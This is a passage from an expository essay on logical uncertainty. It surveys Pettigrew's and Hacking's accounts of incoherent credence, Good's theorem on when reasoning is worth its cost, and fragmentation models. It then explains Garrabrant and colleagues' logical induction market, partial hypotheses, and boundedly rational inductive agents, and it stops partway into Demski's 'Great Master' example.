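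A reasoner then learns logic the way it learns anything else, by ruling out cases. Suppose it has opinions on three sentences, A, B and C, where C is a convoluted way of saying "A or B".

| What the reasoner has worked out | Cases left | What the two arguments require |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Nothing |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than their sum |
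| A and B can't both be true | 3 | The probability of C is the sum of the other two |

The logic student's position is similar. Until the student finishes the truth table, they haven't ruled out every case in which Peirce's law is false, so they may be 70% confident in it. Once they finish, no such cases remain and they must be certain.

Pettigrew also works out how the reasoner's probabilities should change as the reasoning proceeds. The reasoner spreads probability over the remaining cases in a way that fits their current opinions, deletes the cases that the new reasoning rules out, and scales up the rest. Suppose the reasoner already knows that C means "A or B" and gives A a probability of 1/4, B 2/3 and C 3/4. Only one spread fits these numbers: 2/12 for A and B together, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. On discovering that A and B exclude each other, the reasoner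 deletes the first case, and A drops to 1/10, B to 3/5 and C to 7/10. Someone who plans to respond in any other way can be led to accept a series of bets, some before the discovery and some after, that together are certain to lose.

Often, though, more than one spread of probability fits the same opinions. The commenter who tried to reconcile 98% for California with 98% for the US was in effect following Pettigrew's rule. Because the commenter had treated the two claims as independent, the probability that the US disappears fell by a factor of about fifty. A person who put 98% on "both" and 2% on "neither" would have started with the same two opinions, but deleting the impossible case would have changed nothing. Both spreads are consistent with Pettigrew's arguments, so those arguments don't remove nostalgebraist's worry that a train of thought can change people's opinions about the world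 without any evidence.

A second worry is that the view is too permissive to rule anything out. Dogramaci objects that any truth might look false to somebody, who would then be free to doubt it. Pettigrew replies that a truth can bind one person without binding everyone. Pettigrew, who has taught logic for years and proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", would be irrational to become only 50% sure of it. The reply is correct, but it covers only people who have already worked out the truth in question. Skipper and Bjerring report in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that the philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1985 that on Hacking's view nobody is irrational as long as they remain unaware of their own incoherence, which would excuse somebody who never thinks at all.

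### When thinking is worth the trouble

Hacking and Pettigrew both answer this complaint with a theorem that Good published in 1967. Suppose a ticket costs $5 and pays $10 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd. Someone who gives "odd" a probability of 1/2 expects only to break even by buying it. If they work out the digit first, they will buy the ticket only if the digit is odd, so they have a 1/2 chance of making $5. The calculation is therefore worth $2.50 to them. If they value the time and effort it takes at more than that, they should skip it, as Savage wanted to be able to say. If the ticket is free, they will take it whatever the digit is, so the calculation is worth nothing.

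Good proved that this pattern is general. A person who will condition on what they learn, and then choose the option with the highest expected value, never expects free information to make their choice worse, and expects it to make their choice better if it might change that choice. Pettigrew concludes that a person is to blame for failing to reason when the expected gain from reasoning outweighs the time and effort it takes.

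This matches many ordinary judgements. *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies 2015) discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is nearby and that being near one is dangerous, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows that being near a bear cub is dangerous, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly seems irrational. By Pettigrew's test, Kelly is badly at fault because a moment's thought might save her life. The test also explains why a logic teacher has less excuse than a new student for doubting a simple law, since the teacher can check it with much less effort.

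The weak point is that the expected gain from calculating depends on the person's own probabilities, so groundless confidence can excuse them from checking. Suppose someone is 99% sure, for no reason, that the 87,653rd digit is odd. By their own estimate, working it out would raise the expected profit on the $5 ticket from $4.90 to $4.95. If the calculation costs more than five cents, they may skip it. And since they haven't ruled out either answer, nothing in Pettigrew's account counts against the 99% itself.

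Deciding whether to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, treats this regress as a general problem for theories that include a reasoner's limits in the decision. In practice, people stop deliberating without having calculated that they should.

Good's theorem also explains why Pettigrew still requires ideal agents to be logically omniscient. An agent that can reason instantly and without effort should pursue any gain from reasoning, however small. Many logical truths will never affect a decision, but in a version of the theorem about accuracy, the agent expects any information that might change its probabilities to make them more accurate. An agent that reasons without effort should therefore learn every logical truth. It needn't know every fact about the world, because learning those facts would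 still require observation.

An agent that knew everything that follows from its beliefs would need more than plenty of memory and time. Pettigrew works with propositional logic, the logic of truth tables, where a fast enough machine could answer every question. In arithmetic, however, no program that always halts can tell the provable sentences from the refutable ones, so an agent that had all those answers would need something like a halting oracle.

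### Why it is not enough to require the obvious steps

Most people would like a firmer rule against obvious mistakes. Anyone who understands the word "and" should see that "it is sunny and windy" can't be more probable than "it is sunny", whatever they expect to gain by thinking about it. A natural proposal is to require people to respect the obvious consequences of their beliefs and excuse them from the rest.

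Skipper and Bjerring explain why the proposal fails, as do Elga and Rayo (2021) in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Suppose each sentence in a chain of fifty obviously implies the next. If a person's probabilities never fall from one sentence to the next, then the fiftieth is at least as probable as the first. But the implication from the first to the fiftieth may be far from obvious, and long proofs consist of such small steps. So a single set of probabilities can't respect all the obvious implications without respecting many that aren't obvious.

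Haim Gaifman's earlier work with Marc Snir gave probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. In 2004 he proposed instead to model reasoners with limited deductive resources by requiring coherence only among the limited set of sentences they are working with. This excludes long deductions whose intermediate steps lie outside that set. Restricting the language is not always enough. Eells pointed out, against a related proposal by Daniel Garber, that even a small language contains tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise if it allows "and", "or" and "not" to combine sentences without limit. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of logical omniscience because reasoning takes effort in any language, not because their vocabulary is restricted.

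Skipper and Bjerring build the effort of reasoning directly into the theory. They fix a set of simple inference rules and describe a reasoner by the number of steps, n, it can take. Its initial probabilities may be incoherent to any degree. But if B follows from A in at most n steps, and the reasoner gives A a probability of 70%, then it can reason its way to a probability of at least 70% for B within its n steps. This doesn't require the reasoner to be able to reach every consequence of its beliefs, because two n-step inferences chained together may take more than n steps.

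In an impossible case, A and B may each be true while "A and B" is false. The usual definition of conditional probability, which divides the probability of "A and B" by that of B, then stops making sense. Skipper and Bjerring replace it with one that counts the cases in which A and B are both true, and Bayes's theorem still holds. A more serious problem is that reasoning in their model can never lower the reasoner's probability for an ordinary claim, because it adds truths to the cases but never deletes a case. For example, a person who starts out 30% sure of a hidden contradiction can become certain of its negation and remain 30% sure of the contradiction.

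The model also covers only what a reasoner can infer, not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring are content with that. They see no more reason for a formal theory to prescribe which inferences people make than which evidence they collect, and someone who drew every conclusion within reach would fill their head with trivia. Pettigrew does want to say when people should make the effort to draw an inference, but regards the two projects as complementary.

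Elga and Rayo instead give up the assumption that a person has a single set of probabilities. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty will blow up Dr Watson unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. It is obviously rational for Watson to look. But an ideal Bayesian would already be certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking would be wasted.

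Elga and Rayo's alternative starts from everyday lapses of memory. Two people are trying to complete an English word that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other can use this knowledge when writing a letter, or when asked whether "dreamt" ends in "MT", but not when filling in the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent such a person by a table with a row for each kind of situation. Each row has its own coherent probabilities, and the person should act on the row for the situation they are in.

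Logical competence then means having each obvious implication available when one is attending to the sentences involved. Gottlob Frege understood every axiom of his system of logic, yet missed the contradiction in it until Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a letter. On this account, Frege had the necessary pieces, but no single row of his table contained them all. Thinking brings such pieces together, as when Moriarty's associate offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a tangled sentence about the weather is true. Watson takes the sentence apart and finds that one half simplifies to "it is sunny" and the other to "it is windy and not sunny". At each step, he attends to a new fragment, and every row of his table is conditioned on what has just become obvious. By the end, all the rows give the sentence probability 0, and Watson declines the bet.

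This handles the contradiction that Skipper and Bjerring's reasoner couldn't get rid of, and it treats the choice of what to think about next as an ordinary decision with benefits and drawbacks. But Watson's confidence in a claim can no longer be stated simply as a number, because the rows may give different values. Even the local requirement can be too strict. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, a card is drawn from a shuffled pack. A player may know that the chance of an ace is 4/52, of a heart 13/52 and of the ace of hearts 1/52, and still not have worked out that the chance of an ace or a heart is 16/52. Elga and Rayo accept that a realistic standard of what is obvious would be messy and vary from person to person.

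Schwarz doubts that a tidy theory is possible. A realistic model would drop the assumption that people have instant access to all their information, ideally without relying on guesses about how the mind stores it. But what a person can call to mind at a given moment may depend on details of the brain that follow no simple pattern at the level of beliefs.

### What the ideal is for

Smithies thinks that logical omniscience describes what good reasoning aims at, even though every ordinary person falls short of it and usually has a good excuse. He imagines a demon who deceives someone's senses, leaving the victim with false beliefs about almost everything. The victim may still be perfectly rational. If the demon instead makes contradictions seem true and sound inferences seem faulty, it damages the victim's rationality. Smithies concludes that mistakes about logic are failures of reason in a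 way that mistakes about the world are not.

The demon's victim, though, gets the simplest logic wrong. To extend the point to less obvious truths such as Peirce's law, Smithies borrows Christensen's argument that respecting logical relationships is part of thinking well, and that someone who always did so would be logically omniscient. Richard Foley had objected that knowing all the facts is just as much an ideal, yet nobody calls ignorance of facts irrational. Smithies answers that one can reason perfectly from limited evidence. But the student who hasn't yet drawn up the truth table has made no reasoning mistake either. The argument works only if unfinished reasoning counts as bad reasoning, and by everyday standards it doesn't. Smithies can accept this, since he claims only that the student falls short of an ideal standard and agrees that ordinary standards are more relaxed.

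He also isn't troubled that nobody can meet the ideal. People with Capgras delusion can't help believing that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife, but the belief is still irrational. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper raises a different objection, which would apply even to an agent that never makes a mistake. Suppose that such an agent proves a theorem and then gets strong but misleading evidence that its reasoning is faulty, for example that someone has given it a drug that causes people to make errors in proofs. Ignoring this evidence would seem dogmatic. If so, the duty to be certain of logic conflicts with the duty to follow the evidence, and even ideal rationality doesn't include logical omniscience.

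Jennifer Carr (2022) defends the ideal by criticising theories of bounded rationality. As Lopez-Wild recounts it, Carr observes that these theories excuse people for some limitations and not for others. They require less of someone with a poor memory, but not of someone disposed to bias or delusional reasoning. Carr argues that only convention and context determine which limitations count as excuses. Anyone who wants a standard that doesn't change with the judge's purposes must therefore turn to the ideal, even though nobody can meet it.

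Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* is in part an answer to Carr. Thorstad argues that only cognitive architecture, the lasting features of a mind, changes what rationality requires. The limited capacity of working memory is part of that architecture, but its current contents are not. This distinction is principled, though it means that what is rational for one person may not be rational for another with different abilities, which Thorstad accepts. One of the paper's aims is to work out what role ideals still have in a bounded theory. His later book, *Inquiry Under Bounds*, develops a theory of rational inquiry for bounded agents, which suits cases like Kelly's, where the fault lies in not having stopped to think.

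*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, uses Carr's own demand for robust norms to argue against pure idealisation. A result about perfect reasoners is robust only if it also holds for other kinds of reasoners, and someone has to check whether it does. For example, sometimes no program can carry out conditioning.

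Lopez-Wild looks for a position between Carr's and Thorstad's. He complains that if everyone is irrational, there is no interesting difference between a careful planner and someone who relies on horoscopes. That overstates the problem, because a defender of the ideal can say that the planner comes closer to it. He proposes holding people only to norms that some computer program could satisfy. Computability doesn't depend on anyone's abilities or purposes, so the standard is as general as Carr wants, and it is consistent with the principle that nobody ought to do what they can't. He ruled out de Finetti's infinite lottery on this basis.

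But this standard ignores limits on time, so if a program could eventually solve Moriarty's problem, then by this standard Watson has no excuse for needing the note. These views also don't settle how confident Watson should be in a particular answer before looking. The ideal probability is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, but someone who doesn't know whether the answer is right can't use that rule. Hacking and Pettigrew would allow Watson any number. To explain why 10% is a better guess than 60% for an unknown digit of pi, a theory needs a way to tell good guesses from bad ones before the answer is known.

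## How logical induction forms beliefs from hypotheses that cover only some questions

Bayes's rule describes how evidence changes a reasoner's beliefs, but it is much less clear that the rule can describe how further thinking changes them. Researchers who study logical uncertainty call this the *two-update problem*.

The reasoner gave the push-button box a 0.8 chance of tossing a fair coin and a 0.2 chance of following the digits of pi. After the box printed three 1s, the reasoner left the probability of pi at 0.2 because the relevant digits were still unknown to the reasoner. An hour later, the reasoner has worked out the three digits, and all are odd. The probability of pi should now rise to 2/3, although the box has printed nothing new.

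In this small case, conditioning can handle both updates. The reasoner needs a joint distribution over all eight combinations of parities for the three digits, although seven of them are mathematically impossible. After the three 1s, the coin hypothesis has a weight of 0.1, spread evenly over the eight combinations, and the pi hypothesis has 0.025, all of it on "three odd digits". When the reasoner works out the digits, it deletes the other seven combinations, following Pettigrew's rule of deleting cases. This leaves the coin hypothesis with 0.0125 and the pi hypothesis with 0.025, so the pi hypothesis has a probability of 2/3.

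The rule has a problem when the reasoner assigns probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic. Suppose that a program computes starting probabilities for all the ways of marking sentences true or false, and that the reasoner deletes cases as it proves theorems. Let c be the total starting probability of the cases in which every theorem is true. If c were above 0, the deletions would eventually bring the total for the remaining cases below 1.25c. Any theorem would be true in remaining cases with a total of at least c, so its probability would be at least c/(1.25c), or 80%, and a refutable sentence would have at most 20%. A program could then use these probabilities to tell theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. So c is 0. The reasoner is therefore narrowing the cases towards a set to which it gave a starting probability of 0, and nothing ensures that its probabilities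 converge as it does so.

Logical induction, published by Garrabrant and his co-authors in 2016, does not use a fixed starting distribution. Its hypotheses are strategies for correcting the reasoner's probabilities, and the corrections can change as a strategy computes for longer. This makes the strategies hard to score, because Bayes's rule can only score hypotheses whose predictions are fixed in advance. The theory instead treats the corrections as bets and scores each strategy by how its bets turn out.

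### Beliefs as prices

Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but with fourteen 1s they have to stop and count. Garrabrant and colleagues separate what a reasoner has worked out from what it could work out by imagining a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of a formal language and a column for every day. On day n, the reasoner fills in column n with its current probability that each sentence is true.

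A slow *deductive process* runs alongside the reasoner. Each day it outputs a finite list of proved sentences, and it never withdraws any. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to give sentences high probabilities well before they appear on the list, and low probabilities well before their negations appear.

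Each probability is also a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 75% must buy or sell shares in it for 75 cents. The Dutch book argument relies on the same link.

A *trader* is a program that places orders at these prices. Each day it receives the number of the day and works out how many shares to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. Two restrictions apply:

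- The trader must work in polynomial time. On day n it may compute for n² steps, say, or 1000 × n⁵, but not for 2ⁿ.
- Its orders must change continuously with the prices, so that it can't jump from buying to selling when a price moves by a hair.

One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in proportion to the difference in price. It can do this without assessing whether the sentence is true or even representing what the sentence is about.

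### What counts as exploiting the prices

In the Dutch book argument, one certain loss of 30 cents was enough to make the logic student irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues set a weaker standard, under which a reasoner may lose even a lot of money to a trader, as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount.

To make this exact, they need to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. They use the cases that remain open on day n: all the ways of marking sentences true or false that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make everything on the day's list true. In each case, the trader's net worth is its cash, plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence that is true in that case, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. Now collect these amounts for every day and every case still open on that day. The trader *exploits*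 the prices if

- some amount of money is lower than everything in the collection, so that the trader's possible losses have a floor, and
- no amount of money is higher than everything in it, so that its possible gains have no ceiling.

A computable sequence of prices satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a sequence is a *logical inductor*.

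Suppose a gambler bets at even odds on the parities of remote digits of pi and doubles the stake after each loss. Every win puts the gambler a dollar further ahead. But if the digits behave like coin tosses, losing streaks can be any length, so there is no limit to how much the gambler can owe, and the strategy doesn't count as exploiting the prices.

A trader can meet the condition on gains without ever collecting them. Suppose that a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, and that its price sinks towards 0. A trader can spend 50 cents on one share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. It always remains possible that the sentence is true, and in that case the value of the trader's holdings grows without limit. This counts as exploitation, so the price of such a sentence can't sink to 0 in a logical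 inductor.

As an example of an ordinary trade, suppose prg is a slow program and, on day 7, shares in the sentences "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" cost $1 each. A trader sells one share in each sentence.

| Output of prg(7) | Received | Paid out | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Anything else | $2 | $0 | $2 |

The trader makes at least a dollar without running the program. One such trade doesn't violate the criterion, because the trader can make at most $2 from it. A violation requires the mistake to recur for inputs 8, 9 and later.

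With less extreme prices, the trader has to be more careful. If each sentence costs 60 cents, selling both brings in $1.20. Until the deductive process rules out the absurd case in which prg(7) is both 0 and 1, the trader could lose 80 cents in that case, or $800 with a thousand such pairs open at once. So it sells one pair and waits for the deductive process to settle it, gaining at least 20 cents, before looking for another overpriced pair. Its net worth never falls below −80 cents, and rises without limit if overpriced pairs keep appearing. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so the prices on day n of "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1" must come to add up to no more than about $1, however long prg(n) takes to run.

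### How to find the prices

It remains to show that logical inductors exist. The difficulty is that traders' orders depend on prices, and the prices have to allow for those orders. For example, a sentence might amount to "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a trader gains by buying it; at 50 cents or more, it is false and a trader gains by selling it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would have no price at which it did neither. Orders must therefore change continuously with price, so that a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 does neither at some price in between.

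The same holds when traders are combined. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, one trader orders 2 × (0.9 − p) shares in a sentence and another orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. At 70 cents the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the orders cancel. This price is a weighted average of 90 and 30 cents, the prices at which each trader would order nothing. The 90 has twice the weight because the first trader orders twice as many shares for the same difference in price.

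To price many sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined traders want to buy, or lowers it by the number they want to sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders place no net order for any sentence, except to buy at $1 or sell at $0, which can't make a profit. A program can search through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the traders together gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Their gains over all days therefore total less than $1.

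The remaining step is to combine infinitely many traders in a way that a program can manage.

1. List all the efficient traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting off programs that overrun. Admit the kth trader on day k, so that only finitely many are active at any time.
2. Run each trader with a budget of $1, of $2, of $3 and so on, and scale down any order that could lose more than the budget in some case still open.
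3. Multiply the orders of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and add everything up. The weights are so small that the whole combination can never lose more than $2.

Suppose one of these traders could exploit the prices. Its losses are bounded, so one of its budgets is large enough never to restrict its trades. With that budget, its gains grow without limit. Multiplying those gains by a tiny weight and subtracting up to $2 for the losses of all the others still leaves them growing without limit, so the combination's gains would too. But the prices keep the combination's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

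### What the prices learn

The program in this construction starts with no arithmetic built in. It receives only statements such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true" from the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their results from the criterion alone, usually by describing a trader that would grow rich if the result were false.

The price of every sentence converges, for instance, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. The final prices are also coherent. But the probabilities also need to be good before any proof turns up, and good behaviour in the limit doesn't guarantee that. A reasoner could give every sentence a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears, and it would end up certain of exactly the theorems. Another could have coherent final probabilities and still be certain of two incompatible claims until the day it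 evaluates them.

Suppose that prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that no general proof of this exists. The only way to prove the claim for a particular input n is to run the program, which may take until day 2ⁿ or much longer. Because the claims are easy to write down one after another, the price of the nth claim on day n still approaches $1, by a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction*. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, earn at least 5 cents and start again. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, no matter how long their proofs are.

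Other series mix true and false claims. For example, the nth claim might say that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position is the nth value of a function that grows so fast that its fourth value is already too long to write out. Suppose that no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out an infinite selection of these claims that are true more or less often than one time in ten. Then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 60 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and make about 50 cents on each, on average.

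This gives a reason to prefer 10% to 60%, which the approach of Hacking and Pettigrew couldn't supply. The reason applies to a policy rather than a single guess. A bet at 60% on one digit may win, but an efficient trader can keep taking money forever from someone who says 60% about every digit of this kind.

A reasoner can follow a good policy and still look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a series of claims in which the parity of one remote digit decides the first claim, the parity of a second decides the next 10, the parity of a third decides the next 100, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each claim 50%, and a logical inductor learns to do so. But each new cluster makes up about 90% of all the claims so far, so the share of true claims swings between extremes and the reasoner looks badly calibrated almost all the time.

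Prices also come to reflect connections between claims that nobody has proved in general. If exactly three claims in every set of seven are true, and a program can list the sets quickly, then the seven prices come to add up to about $3, even while the reasoner can't tell which three are true. As proofs arrive, one price may drop to $0, and others will rise to keep the total near $3. No single trader has to cover the whole pattern. One may track the total while another tracks an implication between two of the claims, and the prices reflect both.

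The deductive process can also publish observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, so the same market can learn from both evidence and proofs. A reasoner can condition on B by dividing its price for "A and B" by its price for B. The resulting prices form a logical inductor for someone who has accepted B as an axiom. The market's prices also come to reflect the expectation that later prices will be better than current ones.

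*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states that a logical inductor's final probabilities for data dominate Solomonoff's prior, meaning that for a single constant C above 0, they give every finite sequence of 0s and 1s at least C times the probability that the prior gives it. Neither set of probabilities is computable, but a program can approach the logical inductor's by computing one day's prices after another.

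The logical induction criterion leaves part of the two-update problem unsolved. It constrains only the whole history of prices, so it gives no formula for what someone who has just noticed that A implies B should now believe about A. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way their program changes its beliefs isn't very transparent, and they leave room for a more principled account of the individual steps.

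### Hypotheses that leave most questions open

A *partial hypothesis* makes predictions about some questions but not others. Most scientific theories are partial in this sense. A theory of the tides, for example, gives no probability for the result of an election, and this isn't considered a flaw in the theory.

A Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to any evidence the reasoner sees, because the reasoner needs that probability to compute the posterior. Someone therefore has to extend a theory of the tides with probabilities for everything else, and these additions can distort its comparison with other theories. Suppose that a good theory gives 0.9 to each tide that occurs and a worse one gives 0.6. Both also need probabilities for elections, and the person who adds them happens to make the good theory give 0.1 to the candidate who wins and the worse one 0.5. After one tide and one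 election, the good theory has a likelihood of 0.09 and the worse one 0.30, so the evidence favors the worse theory of the tides because of the added election probabilities.

One way round this is to use the reasoner's own current probabilities wherever the theory makes no prediction. An election result then leaves the theory's standing unchanged. But the completed hypothesis depends on everything else the reasoner believes, so nobody can write down its predictions without knowing those beliefs. It also needs a joint distribution, which takes memory to store and time to compute.

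A trader can choose not to trade, in which case it neither gains nor loses and leaves the market price as it is. A trader doesn't need a joint distribution or even a single probability. The trader that compares sentences with their double negations, for example, uses neither. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between their theory and earlier methods that pool the forecasts of many experts. In those methods the experts predict the world, while in logical induction an expert only has to find some fault in the pooled forecast.

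The reasoner as a whole can also leave questions open. On any given day, the program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct sets prices above 0 for only finitely many sentences. If no active trader has placed orders in a sentence or its negation, both have a price of 0. These prices would be incoherent as beliefs, but they mean only that the program has not assigned a probability to either sentence.

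A trader that specialises in tides and one that specialises in elections can both profit, and the prices draw on both. In Bayesian reasoning, by contrast, the probabilities of competing hypotheses sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall.

A trader's profits depend on the prices it trades at, so they don't measure how true its ideas are. For example, about one in ln N of the numbers near a large number N is prime, or about one in 21 near a billion. A trader that applies this rule to prices that ignore it will make money. Once the prices reflect the rule, a second trader that applies it earns nothing, and once they reflect something more accurate, trading on the rule loses money, even though the rule is as true as before. A trader also can't profit from a sentence whose price has already reached $1, so profits are an awkward way to credit a new idea for fitting facts that everyone knows.

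Rewarding traders for being early helps explain why mathematicians work hard to find a formula for a sequence when they could already calculate every term from its definition. An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from the formula, because the definition already determines every term. But in a market, a trader with the formula can correct the prices of terms that the deductive process won't reach for years.

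Kosoy calls a hypothesis that covers only some questions an "incomplete hypothesis". Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism offers an alternative to the market, representing such a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions. The set contains every distribution that agrees with the hypothesis on the questions it covers, and an agent chooses the action with the best guaranteed result across the set. This is closer to Bayesian decision theory than a market is, but it makes the agent assume the worst about everything the hypothesis leaves open.

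### Slow guarantees and arbitrary budgets

All the guarantees of logical induction concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if somebody set every price to 0 on the 23rd day. Satisfying the criterion therefore doesn't show that a reasoner's beliefs on any particular day are good. If Moriarty gives Watson one logic problem and a few seconds, Watson can be 60% confident in the wrong answer without violating the criterion.

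No program can compute in general how long a theorem's price will take to approach $1. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, a day after which the price must stay above the threshold if the sentence is a theorem. Someone could then test any sentence by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a threshold that the price fails to stay above after the computed day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the price will be below some threshold after the day computed for it, and the second search succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

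The proofs about traders suggest why learning can take so long. The trader that profits from claims about prg may have to wait until day 2ⁿ to collect 5 cents on the nth claim before it can safely bet again. Those 5 cents count in full under the criterion, however late they come, but a market that learns only once such a trader has grown rich will take a very long time to learn.

According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory therefore sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. Without these, we can't use the theory to judge whether an actual person has reasoned as well as their time allowed.

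Garrabrant and colleagues don't offer their program for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run either, but which shares with successful statistical methods the basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying something similar with a narrow subject, a small collection of fast traders and approximate prices, and regard whether this would work as an open empirical question. The polynomial time limit isn't essential. A market of faster traders would need less computation but detect fewer patterns. I doubt that slowness counts against a theory of good reasoning, but it is a serious objection to using the theory as a standard for people.

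A trader's money is a poor record of how far the reasoner has come to trust it, compared with the probability a Bayesian assigns to a hypothesis. Each trader's starting weight depends on its place in the program's list, which can be in any computable order. Profits raise the limit on what a trader may stake, but they don't increase its share of the combined trades. The program also never drops a trader, so it keeps computing the trades of those that have lost every bet.

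Solomonoff's prior is similarly arbitrary, since it depends on the choice of programming language, but the weights that result from learning with that prior have a clear meaning. The learned weights in a logical inductor lack such a meaning, so nobody can tell from the program which ideas it has learned to rely on. The theorems still apply because they hold for every logical inductor.

Logical induction also has no way to choose what to think about. Someone who cares about only one conjecture would want to spend their time on sentences that bear on it, but the program takes up traders in the order of its list, regardless of the question. Savage's complaint that the standard theory ignores the time and effort that thinking takes therefore applies to logical induction too. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate decision procedure might use a partly trained logical inductor to predict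 which facts are likely to be related, and sometimes choose to train it further.

### Agents that test promises

A theory of *boundedly rational inductive agents*, published in 2023, starts from decisions instead of logical sentences. The agent faces a series of choices, each with a finite number of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it takes. A hypothesis specifies a recommended option and a promised reward for it. The agent also states the reward it expects from its own choice.

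Such an agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the hypothesis's predictions.

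Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 0.2 and a ticket that pays 1 if some remote digit of pi is a 7. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of 0.5. When the agent tests it, the ticket pays about 0.1 on average, so the total reward falls about 0.4 further below the predicted total with each test. Another hypothesis recommends the sure reward and correctly predicts 0.2. The agent may test the first hypothesis less and less often, and otherwise takes the 0.2. In general, these agents learn to value lotteries at their average payoff, including lotteries on digits they can't predict.

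An auction can produce this behaviour. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, if it has enough money. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money until it can no longer bid, and the agent then doesn't have to run it. Small, increasingly rare allowances give every hypothesis further chances. Money has a meaning here that it lacks in logical induction, because it comes from delivering promised rewards and buys influence over the agent's choices.

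These hypotheses are also partial, even more so than traders. They only need to predict what will happen if the agent takes their advice, not whether any sentence is true, and they can skip decisions they have no information about. The theory also covers games in which the other players predict the agent, where assuming that the agent is logically omniscient can lead to contradictions.

The tradeoff is that the agent has no probabilities for claims that don't affect its rewards, so the theory is of little use to someone who wants to know how likely a conjecture is. Its guarantees are again about the long run, and they rely on repeated testing. Such testing is reasonable when a bad choice means one poor reward among thousands. It is a problem when a hypothesis's advice might be fatal, because an agent that dies during a test can't learn from the result.

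## How an ideal Bayesian comes to trust a predictor

Abram Demski describes a predictor called the *Great Master*, whose very detailed forecasts always come true. Nobody knows how the Master makes them, so a follower has an excellent outside view but no inside view.

A human follower trusts the Master because of the Master's track record. Demski argues that an ideal Bayesian can also learn to trust the Master, but only from an inside view.

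### Why trust needs a hypothesis

1. An ideal Bayesian has a joint distribution over all events, including what the Master will say. It is the weighted average of the joint distributions that its hypotheses give.
2. To trust the Master about a claim X is to find X more probable on the supposition that the Master says it: P(X | the Master says X) > P(X).
3. The joint distribution settles whether this inequality holds. So if the reasoner trusts the Master, its hypotheses must link what the Master says to what happens.
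4. An ideal Bayesian has all its hypotheses in mind at all times. It therefore had every link it could ever come to believe in before the Master said a word.

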